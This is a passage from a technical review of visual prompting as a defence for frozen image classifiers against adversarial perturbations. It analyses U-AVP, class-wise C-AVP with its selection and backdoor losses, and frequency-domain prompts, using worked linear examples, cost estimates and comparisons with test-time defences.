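which runs from 0, when the gradients cancel completely, to 1. (They write that orthogonal gradients are enough for a score of 1, but this is not so in general: (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal and score 0.5. The score is 1 when no pixel has a positive gradient for one image and a negative gradient for another.)

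They then reprogrammed three kinds of network in 14 combinations of original and new task. The table gives four of them, in per cent.

| Original task | New task | Network | Accuracy | Alignment before training the prompt | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | CWNet | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |
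| None (random weights) | MNIST | EfficientNet | 11.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Across all 14, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with alignment measured after training the prompt, but no significant correlation with alignment measured before. Two networks trained on Chinese digits had alignment above 92% before prompt training but did badly on MNIST. Zheng and colleagues explain that before this training, a network tends to put all the new images into one or a few classes, so its gradients are not very informative.

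Englert and Lazić find the later correlation unsurprising and do not see how anyone could use it to predict success. That seems right, since the measurement requires the finished prompt. The correlation also does not show whether alignment causes the success or is a by-product of it. This objection applies less to the linear model itself, because the cancellation is simple arithmetic.

Extending the model to attacks gives a rough idea of the contest, though Zheng and colleagues do not do this. To first order, an attacker with limit ε raises the average loss by ε times the average of $\|g_i\|_1$, since the attacker can follow each image's own gradient. A defender who may change each pixel by up to $D$ lowers it by $D\|\bar g\|_1$, which is $Dr$ times the same average. The defender breaks even when

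$$r = \varepsilon / D .$$

For the cats and dogs, $r$ is 0 because the two classes have exactly opposite gradients, so a prompt of any size won't help. But with ε = 8/255 and a prompt that may change pixels by half their range, the break-even point is about 6%, and most of the alignment scores that Zheng and colleagues measured after training were above that. On this estimate, a large, visible prompt would have a decent chance of working, which is more optimistic than U-AVP's results.

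The estimate is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the gradients stay the same as the prompt grows. That may be reasonable for an attack of 8/255, but a change of half the pixel range moves the image far from where the gradients were computed. Zheng and colleagues say that for larger changes the approximation needs a classifier that is close to linear. Their alignment scores also come from unattacked images and a new task, so they provide little evidence about the gradients used when training a prompt to protect a classifier on its original task.

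### Random networks that a prompt can reprogram

Englert and Lazić prove that one fixed prompt can make some random networks perform a new task with accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%. This is the best theoretical evidence that prompts should not be dismissed for lack of capacity. The proof uses the bias equation directly. The task has two classes, represented by opposite corners of a $d$-dimensional cube. To draw an example, one starts at the corner for its class and flips the sign of each coordinate with probability $1/2 - \tau$. A small $\tau$ makes the task hard because nearly half of the coordinates are then wrong.

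The network has two layers, with $k$ ReLU units, random weights and no biases. Englert and Lazić call the units that happen to push the output the right way for a given task "helpful", and the rest "unhelpful". They look for a prompt $p$ that adds nothing to the sums of the helpful units and the same negative amount to the sums of all the unhelpful ones. If $k$ is no greater than $d$, the rows of the weight matrix $W$ are linearly independent with probability 1, so the equation $Wp = p'$ has a solution for any list of shifts $p'$. These shifts act as biases, so the defender, here the person reprogramming the network, has full control of the biases through $p$.

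The theorem then requires the input dimension $d$ to be large enough, and the width to grow as a power of $d$ without exceeding $d$. The task must become harder as $d$ grows, but $1/\tau$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt{k}$. The size of the cube is also limited. Under these conditions, the expected accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

Englert and Lazić also tested real architectures, which the theorem does not cover. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that badly scaled weights might explain their failures with random networks. Englert and Lazić set the networks' normalisation layers using a batch of random images, left the random weights unchanged, and trained prompts for MNIST. With one setting of the balance between image and prompt, six architectures reached between 72.0% and 91.8% accuracy.

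Neither the theorem nor the experiments involve an attacker. The flipped coordinates in the theorem are random, and random errors largely cancel when a network adds up many coordinates, whereas an attacker's changes all push the sum in the same direction. If τ = 0.05, then on average 55% of an example's coordinates agree with its class and 45% do not. A classifier that adds up the evidence from enough coordinates will be right nearly every time, but its margin is only a tenth of what it would be if they all agreed. An attacker who shifts every coordinate against the correct class by slightly more than a tenth of its size can therefore reverse the answer on a typical example. The helpful units in Englert and Lazić's construction approximately compute this sum. The theorem lets τ shrink as $d$ grows, so the shift the attacker needs shrinks as well.

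Englert and Lazić also prove that training can make reprogramming fail. They consider two-layer ReLU networks trained for a very long time on data in which examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of different classes do not. Each unit's weights end up at zero or along one of two directions, one for each class. For new tasks that run against the difference between those directions, accuracy tends to 50% as the dimension grows, whatever the prompt, as long as the task does not become hard too quickly. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, so no prompt can make such a network robust on those tasks either. This result applies to new tasks that conflict with the old one, whereas U-AVP's classifier keeps its original task.

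### What has been proved

The small network with one ReLU unit is a counterexample to any general theorem that no universal prompt can make a non-robust classifier robust. Besides their result on trained networks, Vardi and colleagues construct a robust network by hand, which can be used to build a larger counterexample. It has one ReLU unit for each of $m$ training images, with weights proportional to that image and a negative bias large enough that only the matching unit is active.

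Suppose someone removes those biases and freezes the network. A prompt can restore them by the same equation as before if the images are linearly independent. Vardi and colleagues do not discuss prompts, but the effect is easy to calculate for $m$ orthogonal images split evenly between two classes. Without biases, an attacker can flip the answer with a change $\sqrt{2/m}$ times as long as the image, in Euclidean distance. For 10,000 images, that is 1.4% of the image's length, but with the prompt in place, flipping the answer can take nearly 25%.

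The construction refutes the general claim, but it isn't a usable defence. The prompt's norm would have to be about 50 times that of an image, far outside the range of valid pixels, and the guarantee covers only the 10,000 images used to build the network.

The gradient and bias equations are exact for any prompt that the defender adds without clipping, and the limit on offsets is exact for linear classifiers. None of the theorems covers a deep convolutional network trained on photographs, so for Chen and colleagues' ResNet18, limited capacity is a plausible explanation supported by one experiment. Extending the linear example to that network is a heuristic, and so is the idea that the network's sensitive units are also its useful ones.

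## Does a separate prompt for each class work better?

In the cats and dogs example, an offset of +0.15 protects every cat and an offset of −0.15 would protect every dog, so a defender who knew which animal was in the photograph could protect both. Chen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with ten prompts, one for each class. This roughly doubled the accuracy of their universal prompt, U-AVP, but only after they changed the training method. They called the finished method class-wise adversarial visual prompting, or C-AVP.

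### Training each prompt on its own class

Their direct version, C-AVP-v0, splits the training images by class and gives each of the $N$ classes its own prompt. If $D_i$ is the set of training images of class $i$, the objective is

$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_i}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta_i),\,i)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_i}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x'+\delta_i),\,i)\Big]\Big\}.$$

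Each prompt appears in only one term of the sum, so training the ten prompts together is equivalent to running U-AVP ten times, each time on images of a single class.

At test time the defender does not know the class, and so does not know which prompt to add. Chen and colleagues' rule is to try them all. The defender adds each prompt in turn, notes the classifier's confidence $f_i$ in the class that the prompt belongs to, and answers with the class whose confidence is highest:

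$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_i\, f_i(x+\delta_i).$$

Choosing a prompt and choosing an answer are therefore the same decision, and every wrong choice of prompt is a wrong answer.

The direct version had a standard accuracy of 19.69% and a robust accuracy of 13.91% against PGD-10, both lower than U-AVP's. The problem must be in the training rather than a lack of capacity. If all ten prompts were identical, the rule would give the same answers as a universal prompt, so the best set of ten prompts must be at least as good as the best single one.

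The cat prompt is trained only on images of cats, all labelled "cat". It can easily reach a low loss by becoming a pattern that makes the classifier answer "cat" for any image. Attacks then have little effect, since the answer no longer depends on the image, and the objective contains no penalty for turning dogs into cats. Chen and colleagues compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with a classifier's training so that a small trigger in any image produces a class of the attacker's choice. Adding the wrong class's prompt to an image has the same effect as a trigger, even though nobody has tampered with the classifier. Salman and colleagues' patches worked in a similar way, but the user already knew the class.

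If all ten prompts were perfect triggers, every confidence in the rule would be close to 1, and the defender would have to choose among ten nearly equal values. Choosing at random would be right 10% of the time.

### The three added losses

To prevent this, Chen and colleagues train the prompts together and add three losses. Each loss compares two confidences and stops falling once the one that should be higher leads by a margin τ, which they set to 0.1.

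The selection loss asks for what the rule needs. The true class $y$, with its own prompt, should have a higher confidence than any other class has with *its* own prompt:

$$\ell_1=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max\Big\{\max_{k\ne y} f_k(x+\delta_k)-f_y(x+\delta_y),\;-\tau\Big\}.$$

The backdoor loss penalises triggers directly. When the trainer adds prompt $i$ to an image of some other class, the classifier should still prefer the image's true class to class $i$:

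$$\ell_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,y\ne i}\max\big\{f_i(x+\delta_i)-f_y(x+\delta_i),\;-\tau\big\}.$$

The own-prompt loss compares confidences in the true class only. These should be higher with the matching prompt than with any other:

$$\ell_3=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max\Big\{\max_{k\ne y} f_y(x+\delta_k)-f_y(x+\delta_y),\;-\tau\Big\}.$$

The full objective is the direct version's objective plus $\gamma(\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3)$, with γ = 3.

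The example below uses one photograph of a cat and a classifier with three classes. The confidences are invented, and the selection rule uses only those in bold.

| Prompt added | Direct version: cat | dog | ship | C-AVP: cat | dog | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat prompt | **0.96** | 0.03 | 0.01 | **0.80** | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Dog prompt | 0.01 | **0.98** | 0.01 | 0.55 | **0.40** | 0.05 |
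| Ship prompt | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0.97** | 0.60 | 0.10 | **0.30** |

With the direct version's prompts, the dog prompt scores higher than the cat prompt, 0.98 to 0.96, so the defender classifies the cat as a dog. With C-AVP's prompts, the cat prompt scores higher, 0.80 to 0.40. The losses on this photograph are as follows.

| Loss | Direct version | C-AVP |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.02 | 0.40 − 0.80, cut off at −0.1 |
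| Backdoor, dog prompt | 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97 | 0.40 − 0.55, cut off at −0.1 |
| Backdoor, ship prompt | 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95 | 0.30 − 0.60, cut off at −0.1 |
| Own-prompt | 0.02 − 0.96, cut off at −0.1 | 0.60 − 0.80, cut off at −0.1 |

In the direct version, the backdoor loss is by far the largest. The own-prompt loss is already at its minimum, because a trigger for "dog" also lowers the confidence in "cat" to almost zero. The own-prompt loss can only matter once the backdoor loss has raised that confidence again.

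If the confidences are probabilities, minimizing the backdoor loss also achieves much of what the selection loss is meant to achieve. At the minimum, the probability of a wrong class $i$ with prompt $i$ is at least 0.1 below that of the true class. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so class $i$ cannot have more than 0.45. The rule is then right whenever the matching prompt gives the true class more than 0.45.

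This scheme has a gap because all three added losses, as Chen and colleagues write them, use unattacked images. Attacks appear only in the direct version's objective, which applies the correct class's prompt to them. In the example, the training attack is designed to lower the cat's 0.80, but not to raise the dog's 0.40. An attack that changed these values to 0.60 and 0.65 would defeat the selection rule, even though the classifier might still answer "cat" with the cat prompt in place.

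### What C-AVP gains

C-AVP reached a standard accuracy of 57.57% and a robust accuracy of 34.75% against PGD-10, using the same ResNet18 and ε of 8/255 as U-AVP. Chen and colleagues report these as 2.1-fold and 2-fold gains over conventional visual prompting, figures that match a comparison with U-AVP. Always giving the same answer would score 10% on both measures, so the classifier can clearly still recognise something under attack with these prompts.

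C-AVP still lowers standard accuracy by 37 points. By the calculation used for U-AVP, it improves overall accuracy only when more than about 52% of incoming images are attacked, compared with 80% for U-AVP and 19% for an adversarially trained network. C-AVP keeps about 60% of its correct answers under attack, almost the same share as U-AVP, so its robust accuracy has risen in proportion to its standard accuracy.

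Longer attacks give some reason for caution. Going from 10 steps of PGD to 50 lowered C-AVP's robust accuracy by 0.24 points, to 34.51%, but going from 50 to 100 lowered it by another 0.88, to 33.63%. An attack that is close to its limit should gain less from extra steps, not more, so a longer or better attack would probably have found more errors. (Later retests by Xu and colleagues ranged from about 32% to almost zero, depending on the selection rule and on whether the attack used the prompts.)

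Chen and colleagues also trained the prompts with different combinations of the added losses. The results, in per cent, show which of them matter.

| Added losses | Standard accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct version) | 19.69 | 13.91 |
| Selection | 22.72 | 13.01 |
| Backdoor | 40.01 | 25.40 |
| Own-prompt | 17.44 | 11.78 |
| Selection and backdoor | 57.03 | 32.39 |
| Selection and own-prompt | 26.02 | 15.80 |
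| All three | 57.57 | 34.75 |

Only the combinations that included the backdoor loss did better than U-AVP, which supports the backdoor explanation. The own-prompt loss gave slightly worse results by itself, as expected if triggers already satisfy it, but adding it to the other two losses raised robust accuracy by 2.36 points.

The selection loss's small effect on its own is harder to explain, since it directly targets the right outcome. One possible reason is that it corrects only the strongest wrong prompt for each photograph, while the backdoor loss acts on all nine wrong prompts.

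These ten prompts are the same size in every row, so the difference between 19.69% and 57.57% comes entirely from the objective. This complicates Chen and colleagues' explanation that U-AVP failed because it lacked capacity. Ten prompts have more capacity than one, but the extra capacity did not help until the training stopped producing triggers.

Xu and colleagues later trained class-wise prompts that alter an image's frequencies, using a loss much like the backdoor loss but computed on attacked images. Without this loss, the standard accuracy of a normally trained ResNet18 fell from 87.12% to 10.01%. The backdoor effect alone does not explain this drop. Xu and colleagues add the prompt for the class the classifier first predicts, which is correct for about 95% of unattacked images. A prompt that acts as a trigger for the correct class would do no harm, so something else must have gone wrong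 in that run.

Chen and colleagues suggest leaving out the own-prompt loss to save computation, but the saving should be small. All three losses compare confidences from the same passes through the classifier, one for each photograph with each prompt, and the selection and backdoor losses already need every pass.

Most of C-AVP's remaining errors are between classes that look alike. For instance, Chen and colleagues' plot of which prompt the rule selects for each class shows that C-AVP often confuses aeroplanes with ships.

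### Where a gain can come from

The selection rule has an odd property when the classifier is linear. Suppose the defender compares logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before it converts them to probabilities, and that these are $f_i(x)=w_i^\top x+b_i$. Then

$$f_i(x+\delta_i)=w_i^\top x+\big(b_i+w_i^\top\delta_i\big).$$

The prompt affects only the bracketed term, which is the same for every image. Ten prompts, each the size of the image, therefore have the same effect as changing the ten class biases. An attacker who wants class $j$ to beat class $i$ can still move the difference between their scores by $\varepsilon\|w_i-w_j\|_1$.

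A single universal prompt $\delta$ could usually set the same biases as the separate class prompts $\delta_i$. It would have to satisfy ten equations, $w_i^\top\delta=w_i^\top\delta_i$, and it has thousands of adjustable values. A solution exists whenever the $w_i$ are linearly independent, but it may require values outside the valid pixel range.

Separate prompts fail in the cat-and-dog example. An attacked cat scores −0.11, where a positive score means "cat". The cat prompt raises the score to +0.04, which favours "cat" by 0.04, while the dog prompt lowers it to −0.26, which favours "dog" by 0.26. The rule therefore picks "dog", and robust accuracy is back to 0%. The two offsets would protect both animals if the defender knew which one was in the picture, but the defender has to infer that from the attacked image, and the offsets cancel when the two results are compared.

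Any gain beyond a change of class biases must therefore come from nonlinearity. With three or more classes, comparing probabilities instead of logits already introduces some nonlinearity. A universal prompt can only shift the frozen classifier's boundaries between classes, but class-wise prompts can do more. The rule computes the cat's score at $x+\delta_{\text{cat}}$ and the dog's at $x+\delta_{\text{dog}}$, so the boundary where the two scores are equal need not resemble any boundary of the frozen classifier.

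A small invented classifier shows that this can make a real difference. It uses two pixels. Pixel $u$ is 0.7 in cats and 0.3 in dogs, while pixel $v$ is 0.9 in every photograph. The score for "cat" is

$$s=2u-1+40\,|v-0.5|-16,$$

and the score for "dog" is $-s$. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value. The last two terms cancel on unattacked photographs, so cats score +0.4, dogs score −0.4 and standard accuracy is 100%. With ε = 8/255, however, an attacker can move $s$ by 1.25 through $v$ alone, and robust accuracy is 0%.

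No universal prompt can protect both classes, because for any choice of $v$ the attacker can still vary $s$ over a range of at least 1.25, and the two classes are only 0.8 apart.

Now let the cat prompt lower $v$ from 0.9 to 0.1, and let the dog prompt change nothing. If the attacker adds $t$ to $v$, the two scores in the selection rule are

$$\text{cat: } (2u-1)-40t, \qquad \text{dog: } (1-2u)-40t.$$

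The attack changes both values by the same amount, so the change cancels when they are compared. The rule answers "cat" whenever $u$ is above 0.5, and the attacker can move $u$ by only 0.03. Robust accuracy is 100%, even against an attacker who knows both prompts.

The example works only if a sensitive pixel's effect reverses between two places that the prompts can reach. Chen and colleagues did not investigate whether C-AVP's prompts rely on anything similar in the ResNet18, so their experiment shows a gain over U-AVP but not how the network produces it.

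### Compared with defences that adapt to each image

Chen and colleagues compared C-AVP with three test-time defences, which also work on a trained classifier but do extra computation for each incoming image. They chose these from the nine that Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The choice is fair because only these three started from a classifier with a robust accuracy of 0%.

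- Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision*, adjust the image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered versions of it.
- Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, add random noise to the image and use a second network to remove it in ten steps. They do this ten times and average the classifier's answers.
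- *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (2021) leaves the image alone and adds offsets to the values inside the network, to bring them closer to patterns learned from ordinary images. It reports raising the accuracy of normally trained networks under PGD from almost 0% to nearly 40%.

In the table, time is relative to the same classifier without the defence. The last column gives the robust accuracy that Croce and colleagues measured using attacks designed for each defence.

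| Defence | Time per image | Standard accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | Attacks designed for the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Holtz and Mishne | 518× | 85.9 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Yoon, Hwang and Lee | 176× | 91.1 | 40.3 | 33.7 |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | 56.1 | 50.6 | 5.6 (ε = 2/255) |
| C-AVP | 1.4× | 57.6 | 34.8 | Not tested |

Chen and colleagues report that C-AVP is by far the fastest defence in their comparison, but they acknowledge that it is not the most robust. In their results, Yoon, Hwang and Lee's defence beats it by 5.5 points on robust accuracy and by more than 33 points on standard accuracy, so it is the better choice if a defender can accept the extra time.

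The 50.6% for closed-loop control may not be comparable with the result for C-AVP. According to Croce and colleagues, the method's inventors reported 50% against PGD at ε = 2/255 but only 11% at 8/255. Chen and colleagues give no ε for this comparison. If their figure is for 2/255, closed-loop control was tested with an ε four times smaller than C-AVP was, and C-AVP may be the more robust of the two.

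The last column matters more than these differences. The closed-loop defence seemed to work because the attacks ignored it. Croce and colleagues rebuilt it and measured 34.5% accuracy on adversarial images made by attacking the undefended network. They then attacked the defended network, approximating each gradient by keeping the defence's offsets fixed, and the same 20-step attack cut accuracy to 9.5%. A stronger version of PGD cut it to 5.6%. Shi, Holtz and Mishne had reported 51.02%, but the figure was 3.7% in the retest.

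C-AVP's 34.8% is now slightly above the best figure in that column, but the comparison would make C-AVP look stronger than the evidence supports. Croce and colleagues' study came out before C-AVP and so did not test it, and a PGD-10 result is weak evidence of how C-AVP would perform against an attack aimed at its ten prompts and its selection rule.

### The cost of trying every prompt

Chen and colleagues claim a 42-fold speedup over classical test-time defences. This figure is 59 divided by 1.4, so it applies only to closed-loop control, the fastest of the three defences. The speedups over the other two would be about 126-fold and 370-fold.

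The times for the three older defences are identical to those that Croce and colleagues published, which were measured on different networks. They caution that such ratios depend on the classifier's architecture, the hardware and the quality of the code. For example, they count five forward and four backward passes per image for closed-loop control, but its measured time was 59 times that of a single forward pass.

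C-AVP's rule, by contrast, needs ten forward passes on CIFAR-10, one for each prompt, but its reported time is only 1.4 times that of one pass. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they measured it. They most likely processed the ten prompted copies of an image as a batch. A modern graphics processor has far more capacity than one 32 × 32 photograph can use, so a batch of ten may take little longer than a single image. The timing may also cover only one pass with a prompt already chosen, and leave out the time spent choosing it.

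Either way, the defense requires about ten times as much arithmetic as the undefended classifier. Someone who classifies one photograph at a time might not notice the difference. A server already running at full capacity would process roughly a tenth as many images per second, and the speedup over closed-loop control would fall from 42 times to about 6 times.

The ten passes can share little computation. In the first layer, the defender can compute $Wx$ once for each image and store the ten shifts $W\delta_i$ in advance. But that layer accounts for less than 1% of a ResNet18's arithmetic, and after the first ReLU the ten copies have to be computed separately.

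With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the rule would need 1,000 passes for each image, compared with 221 for Shi, Holtz and Mishne's defence, the slowest in the table. Storage would also grow, because 1,000 prompts the size of Bahng and colleagues' border contain about 70 million values, nearly three times the number of weights in a ResNet-50. Training would need more passes too, because the added losses use every prompt on every photograph. On CIFAR-10, each training step takes about 21 passes per photograph, including the ten for the attack, compared with 12 for U-AVP. With 1,000 classes, it would take about 1,011, unless the trainer used only a sample of the wrong prompts each time.

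More classes also give the selection rule more chances to go wrong, because an attacker needs only one wrong prompt to beat the right one. Suppose each wrong prompt has a one in a thousand chance of doing so, independently of the others. With nine wrong prompts the rule fails on 0.9% of images, but with 999 it fails on 63%. This exaggerates the problem, since real prompts are not independent and many classes would never be confused.

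Xu and colleagues criticise C-AVP for this extra computation and instead choose the prompt from the classifier's first prediction, which takes two passes regardless of the number of classes. But a successful attack on the frozen classifier makes the first prediction wrong, so the method chooses the wrong prompt. The defence can then succeed only if a prompt made for one class can help the classifier correctly label images of another.

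## Do prompts applied to an image's frequencies work better?

U-AVP and C-AVP add learned pixel values to an image, while two later defences learn changes to the image's frequencies. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduces one for a particular family of transformers, but its prompts are equivalent to added pixel patterns. Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting (PAP), by Xu and colleagues, changes the image in a way that no added pattern can, and it does much better than the older prompts under prompt-unaware attack.

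### Amplitude and phase

The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. Widely spaced stripes (low frequencies) make up the broad areas of light and dark, and closely spaced stripes (high frequencies) make up the fine detail. For one colour channel of $N \times N$ pixels, the transform is

$$\hat x(u,v)=\sum_{n,m}x(n,m)\,e^{-2\pi i(un+vm)/N}=A(u,v)\,e^{i\phi(u,v)}.$$

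Each pair $(u,v)$ stands for one pattern of stripes. The amplitude $A$ is the strength of the stripes, and the phase $\phi$ is their position. The amplitudes and phases of all the patterns are enough to rebuild the image exactly.

Shifting the whole picture sideways, so that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the other, changes only the phases. Amplitudes therefore describe how much coarse or fine striping a picture contains but not where it is, so researchers link them to texture. They link phase to structure because an edge appears where many waves rise at the same place, which depends on the phases.

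People and networks seem to use amplitude and phase differently. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) combined the phases of a photograph of a revolver with the amplitudes of one of a jigsaw puzzle. People still see a revolver, but a convolutional network classified the image as a jigsaw puzzle. The researchers argue that ordinary networks rely too much on amplitude, which noise easily disturbs.

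Results from Xu and colleagues suggest the opposite for adversarial attacks. They took attacked images that a normally trained classifier always got wrong and restored either the original amplitudes or the original phases. Accuracy rose to 13.41% with the amplitudes and 47.81% with the phases, so for a normally trained classifier, more of the damage seems to come from changes to the phase. Both findings can be true, since an attack slightly changes both spectra and does not replace either one.

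### Prompts for the middle and high frequencies

Huang and colleagues wanted to make masked autoencoders (MAE) more robust to attacks. These transformers first learn to fill in the raw pixels of missing patches, then learn to classify. Under a 20-step PGD attack on ImageNet with ε = 1/255, an MAE classifier had 1.9% accuracy, compared with 8.8% for the same architecture with ordinary supervised training. MAE also lost more accuracy than the other models when the researchers kept only the low frequencies of the images. They concluded that learning to predict raw pixels had made MAE depend on fine detail, where attacks make many of their changes.

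Later measurements partly support that picture. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that attacked and natural images differ mostly at high frequencies, but recommends paying more attention to low and middle frequencies. How much each frequency range matters also varies with the model and the data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a normally trained ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart did.

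Huang and colleagues' defence works as follows.

1. Before training, the defender runs the training images through the MAE encoder and sorts the resulting features into 1,000 clusters. The centre of each cluster is its prototype.
2. The defender learns one prompt for each cluster. A mask $m$ sets the prompt to zero at low frequencies, within a radius of one eighth of the image size.
3. At test time, the encoder processes the incoming image, and the defender picks the prompt whose prototype is nearest.
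4. The defender adds that prompt to the image's spectrum, transforms back to pixels, and sums the classifier's scores for the prompted and the unprompted image.

With $\mathcal F$ for the Fourier transform and $p_k$ for the chosen prompt, the prompted image is

$$x_p=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(x)+m\odot p_k\big)=x+\mathcal F^{-1}(m\odot p_k).$$

The second step holds because the Fourier transform is linear. It means that each prompt is a fixed pixel pattern, so everything said earlier about added patterns applies within a cluster. Adding a prompt leaves the attacker's change in the middle and high frequencies intact, although Huang and colleagues describe the prompts as occupying those frequencies and leaving the attacker less room there.

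Prompts learned as pixels and prompts learned over all frequencies can produce exactly the same patterns, but the choice can still affect training. In the paper's ablations, the pixel prompts reached 10.5% accuracy under PGD and the frequency prompts reached 26.6%. The AdamW optimiser sets a separate step size for each learned value, so it can arrive at a different pattern when those values are frequencies.

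The main result is for ImageNet at ε = 1/255, an eighth of the limit in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The full defence raised MAE's robust accuracy under PGD from 1.9% to 69.3%, and standard accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 82.7%. Under AutoAttack, however, robust accuracy was 15.9%. Such a large gap suggests that PGD was failing to find errors that exist. The defence picks the nearest prototype, which gives an attacker no gradient to follow. When Huang and colleagues replaced this step with one that has a gradient, robust accuracy fell to 53.8% under PGD and 14.0% under AutoAttack. They take the remaining robustness as proof that hidden gradients are not the source of the gain, but the 15.5-point drop under PGD suggests that hidden gradients contributed to it.

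It is also unclear where the robustness comes from. Huang and colleagues describe only one training loss, cross-entropy on prompted images without attacks, and Chen and colleagues' ordinary prompt gained no robustness from that kind of training. One possible explanation is that many clusters consist mainly of a few classes, so their prompts push the classifier towards those classes, much as the triggers in C-AVP's direct version did. An attacked image would then be safe as long as it stayed in its cluster. But this cannot fully explain the robustness, because a single universal prompt reached 35.2% under PGD (and 3.8% under AutoAttack).

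The same experiments bear out the worry about C-AVP's cost. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, C-AVP ran out of memory under both C&W and AutoAttack.

### How PAP changes an image

PAP has one phase prompt $p^\phi_k$ and one amplitude prompt $p^A_k$ for each class $k$, and adds them to the two spectra separately:

$$x_p=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\phi_x+p^\phi_k,\;A_x+w\,p^A_k\big).$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the amplitude prompts. During training, $k$ is usually the true class. At test time, $k$ is the class the frozen classifier predicts without a prompt.

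Xu and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{nat}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{sim}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{mis}}.$$

- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the cross-entropy on attacked images with their true class's prompts.
- $L_{\text{nat}}$ is the same for unattacked images.
- $L_{\text{sim}}$ is a reconstruction loss. It averages $e^{|d|}$ over the pixels, where $d$ is the difference between the prompted attacked image and the original.
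- $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the mismatch loss, a relative of C-AVP's backdoor loss, which applies a random wrong class's prompts to attacked images.

For normally trained classifiers, the weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are 3, 400 and 4. Without $L_{\text{nat}}$, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.12% to 48.27%. Without the reconstruction loss, standard accuracy fell only to 83.64%, and average robust accuracy rose very slightly.

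PAP's standard training uses ten-step PGD attacks at ε = 8/255. These are apparently computed on the frozen classifier alone, since Xu and colleagues retrain the prompts for a separate prompt-aware test. The prompts therefore only have to undo attacks that were computed without them, which is a much easier problem than U-AVP's, where the attacks adapt to every change in the prompt.

Every five epochs (passes through the training data), Xu and colleagues update the amplitude weight from the accuracy on attacked training images:

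$$w\leftarrow w\times\frac{\text{accuracy with amplitude prompts only}}{\text{accuracy with phase prompts only}}.$$

The weight ended at 0 on normally trained classifiers for both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs), so PAP's results on these classifiers come from the phase prompts alone. This fits an earlier trial in which mostly-phase prompts gave 34.44% robust accuracy under PGD and mostly-amplitude prompts gave 5.64%.

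However, the zero weight is weak evidence that amplitude prompts don't help, because the rule itself tends to drive the weight to zero. The numerator measures accuracy with the amplitude prompts at their current weight, so a smaller weight makes them help less, which lowers accuracy and cuts the weight further. A normally trained classifier gets almost no attacked images right without help, so the weight keeps falling until it reaches zero. An adversarially trained classifier still gets nearly half of them right without help, and in that case the amplitude prompts' weight settled at about 0.3.

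### Why the change depends on the image

Adding a quarter turn to a phase multiplies the coefficient by $i$. A coefficient of 3 becomes $3i$, a change of $-3+3i$, while a coefficient of 1 changes by only $-1+i$. In the picture, the prompt slides the stripes by a quarter of their spacing, and the pixels change more when those stripes were strong. An amplitude prompt's effect also depends on the image, but in a different way. It strengthens or weakens the stripes where they already are, so the same prompt can brighten a given pixel in one photograph and darken it in another.

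When $w$ is 0, the phase prompt multiplies each coefficient by a fixed number, $e^{ip^\phi}$. Ignoring clipping, this is a linear filter, which can be written as a matrix $K$ acting on the image. In the first layer,

$$W(Kx)+b=(WK)x+b.$$

A phase prompt changes the effective weights, whereas an added pattern can only shift the biases $b$. The phase prompt therefore removes the obstacle in the linear cats-and-dogs example.

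A smaller invented example shows the difference. A linear classifier takes four pixels in a row as input, with weights of +½, +½, +½ and −½ and a bias of −0.5. The first pixel is 0.6 in cats and 0.4 in dogs, and the others are always 0.5. Cats score +0.05 and dogs −0.05, so standard accuracy is 100%. With ε = 8/255 an attacker can move the score by 0.063, which makes robust accuracy 0%. Protecting both classes would require their scores to be more than 0.125 apart. They are 0.1 apart, and adding the same pattern to every image can't widen that gap.

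Now a phase prompt takes the wave that completes one cycle over the four pixels and slides it one pixel to the right, leaving the other waves in place.

| | Pixels before the prompt | Pixels after the prompt | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Dog | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

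The filter spreads the informative first pixel into exactly the pattern the weights respond to. Changes to the other three pixels now cancel in the score, so the attacker can change the score by at most 0.031. With one universal prompt and a linear classifier, robust accuracy is 100% even if the attacker knows the prompt.

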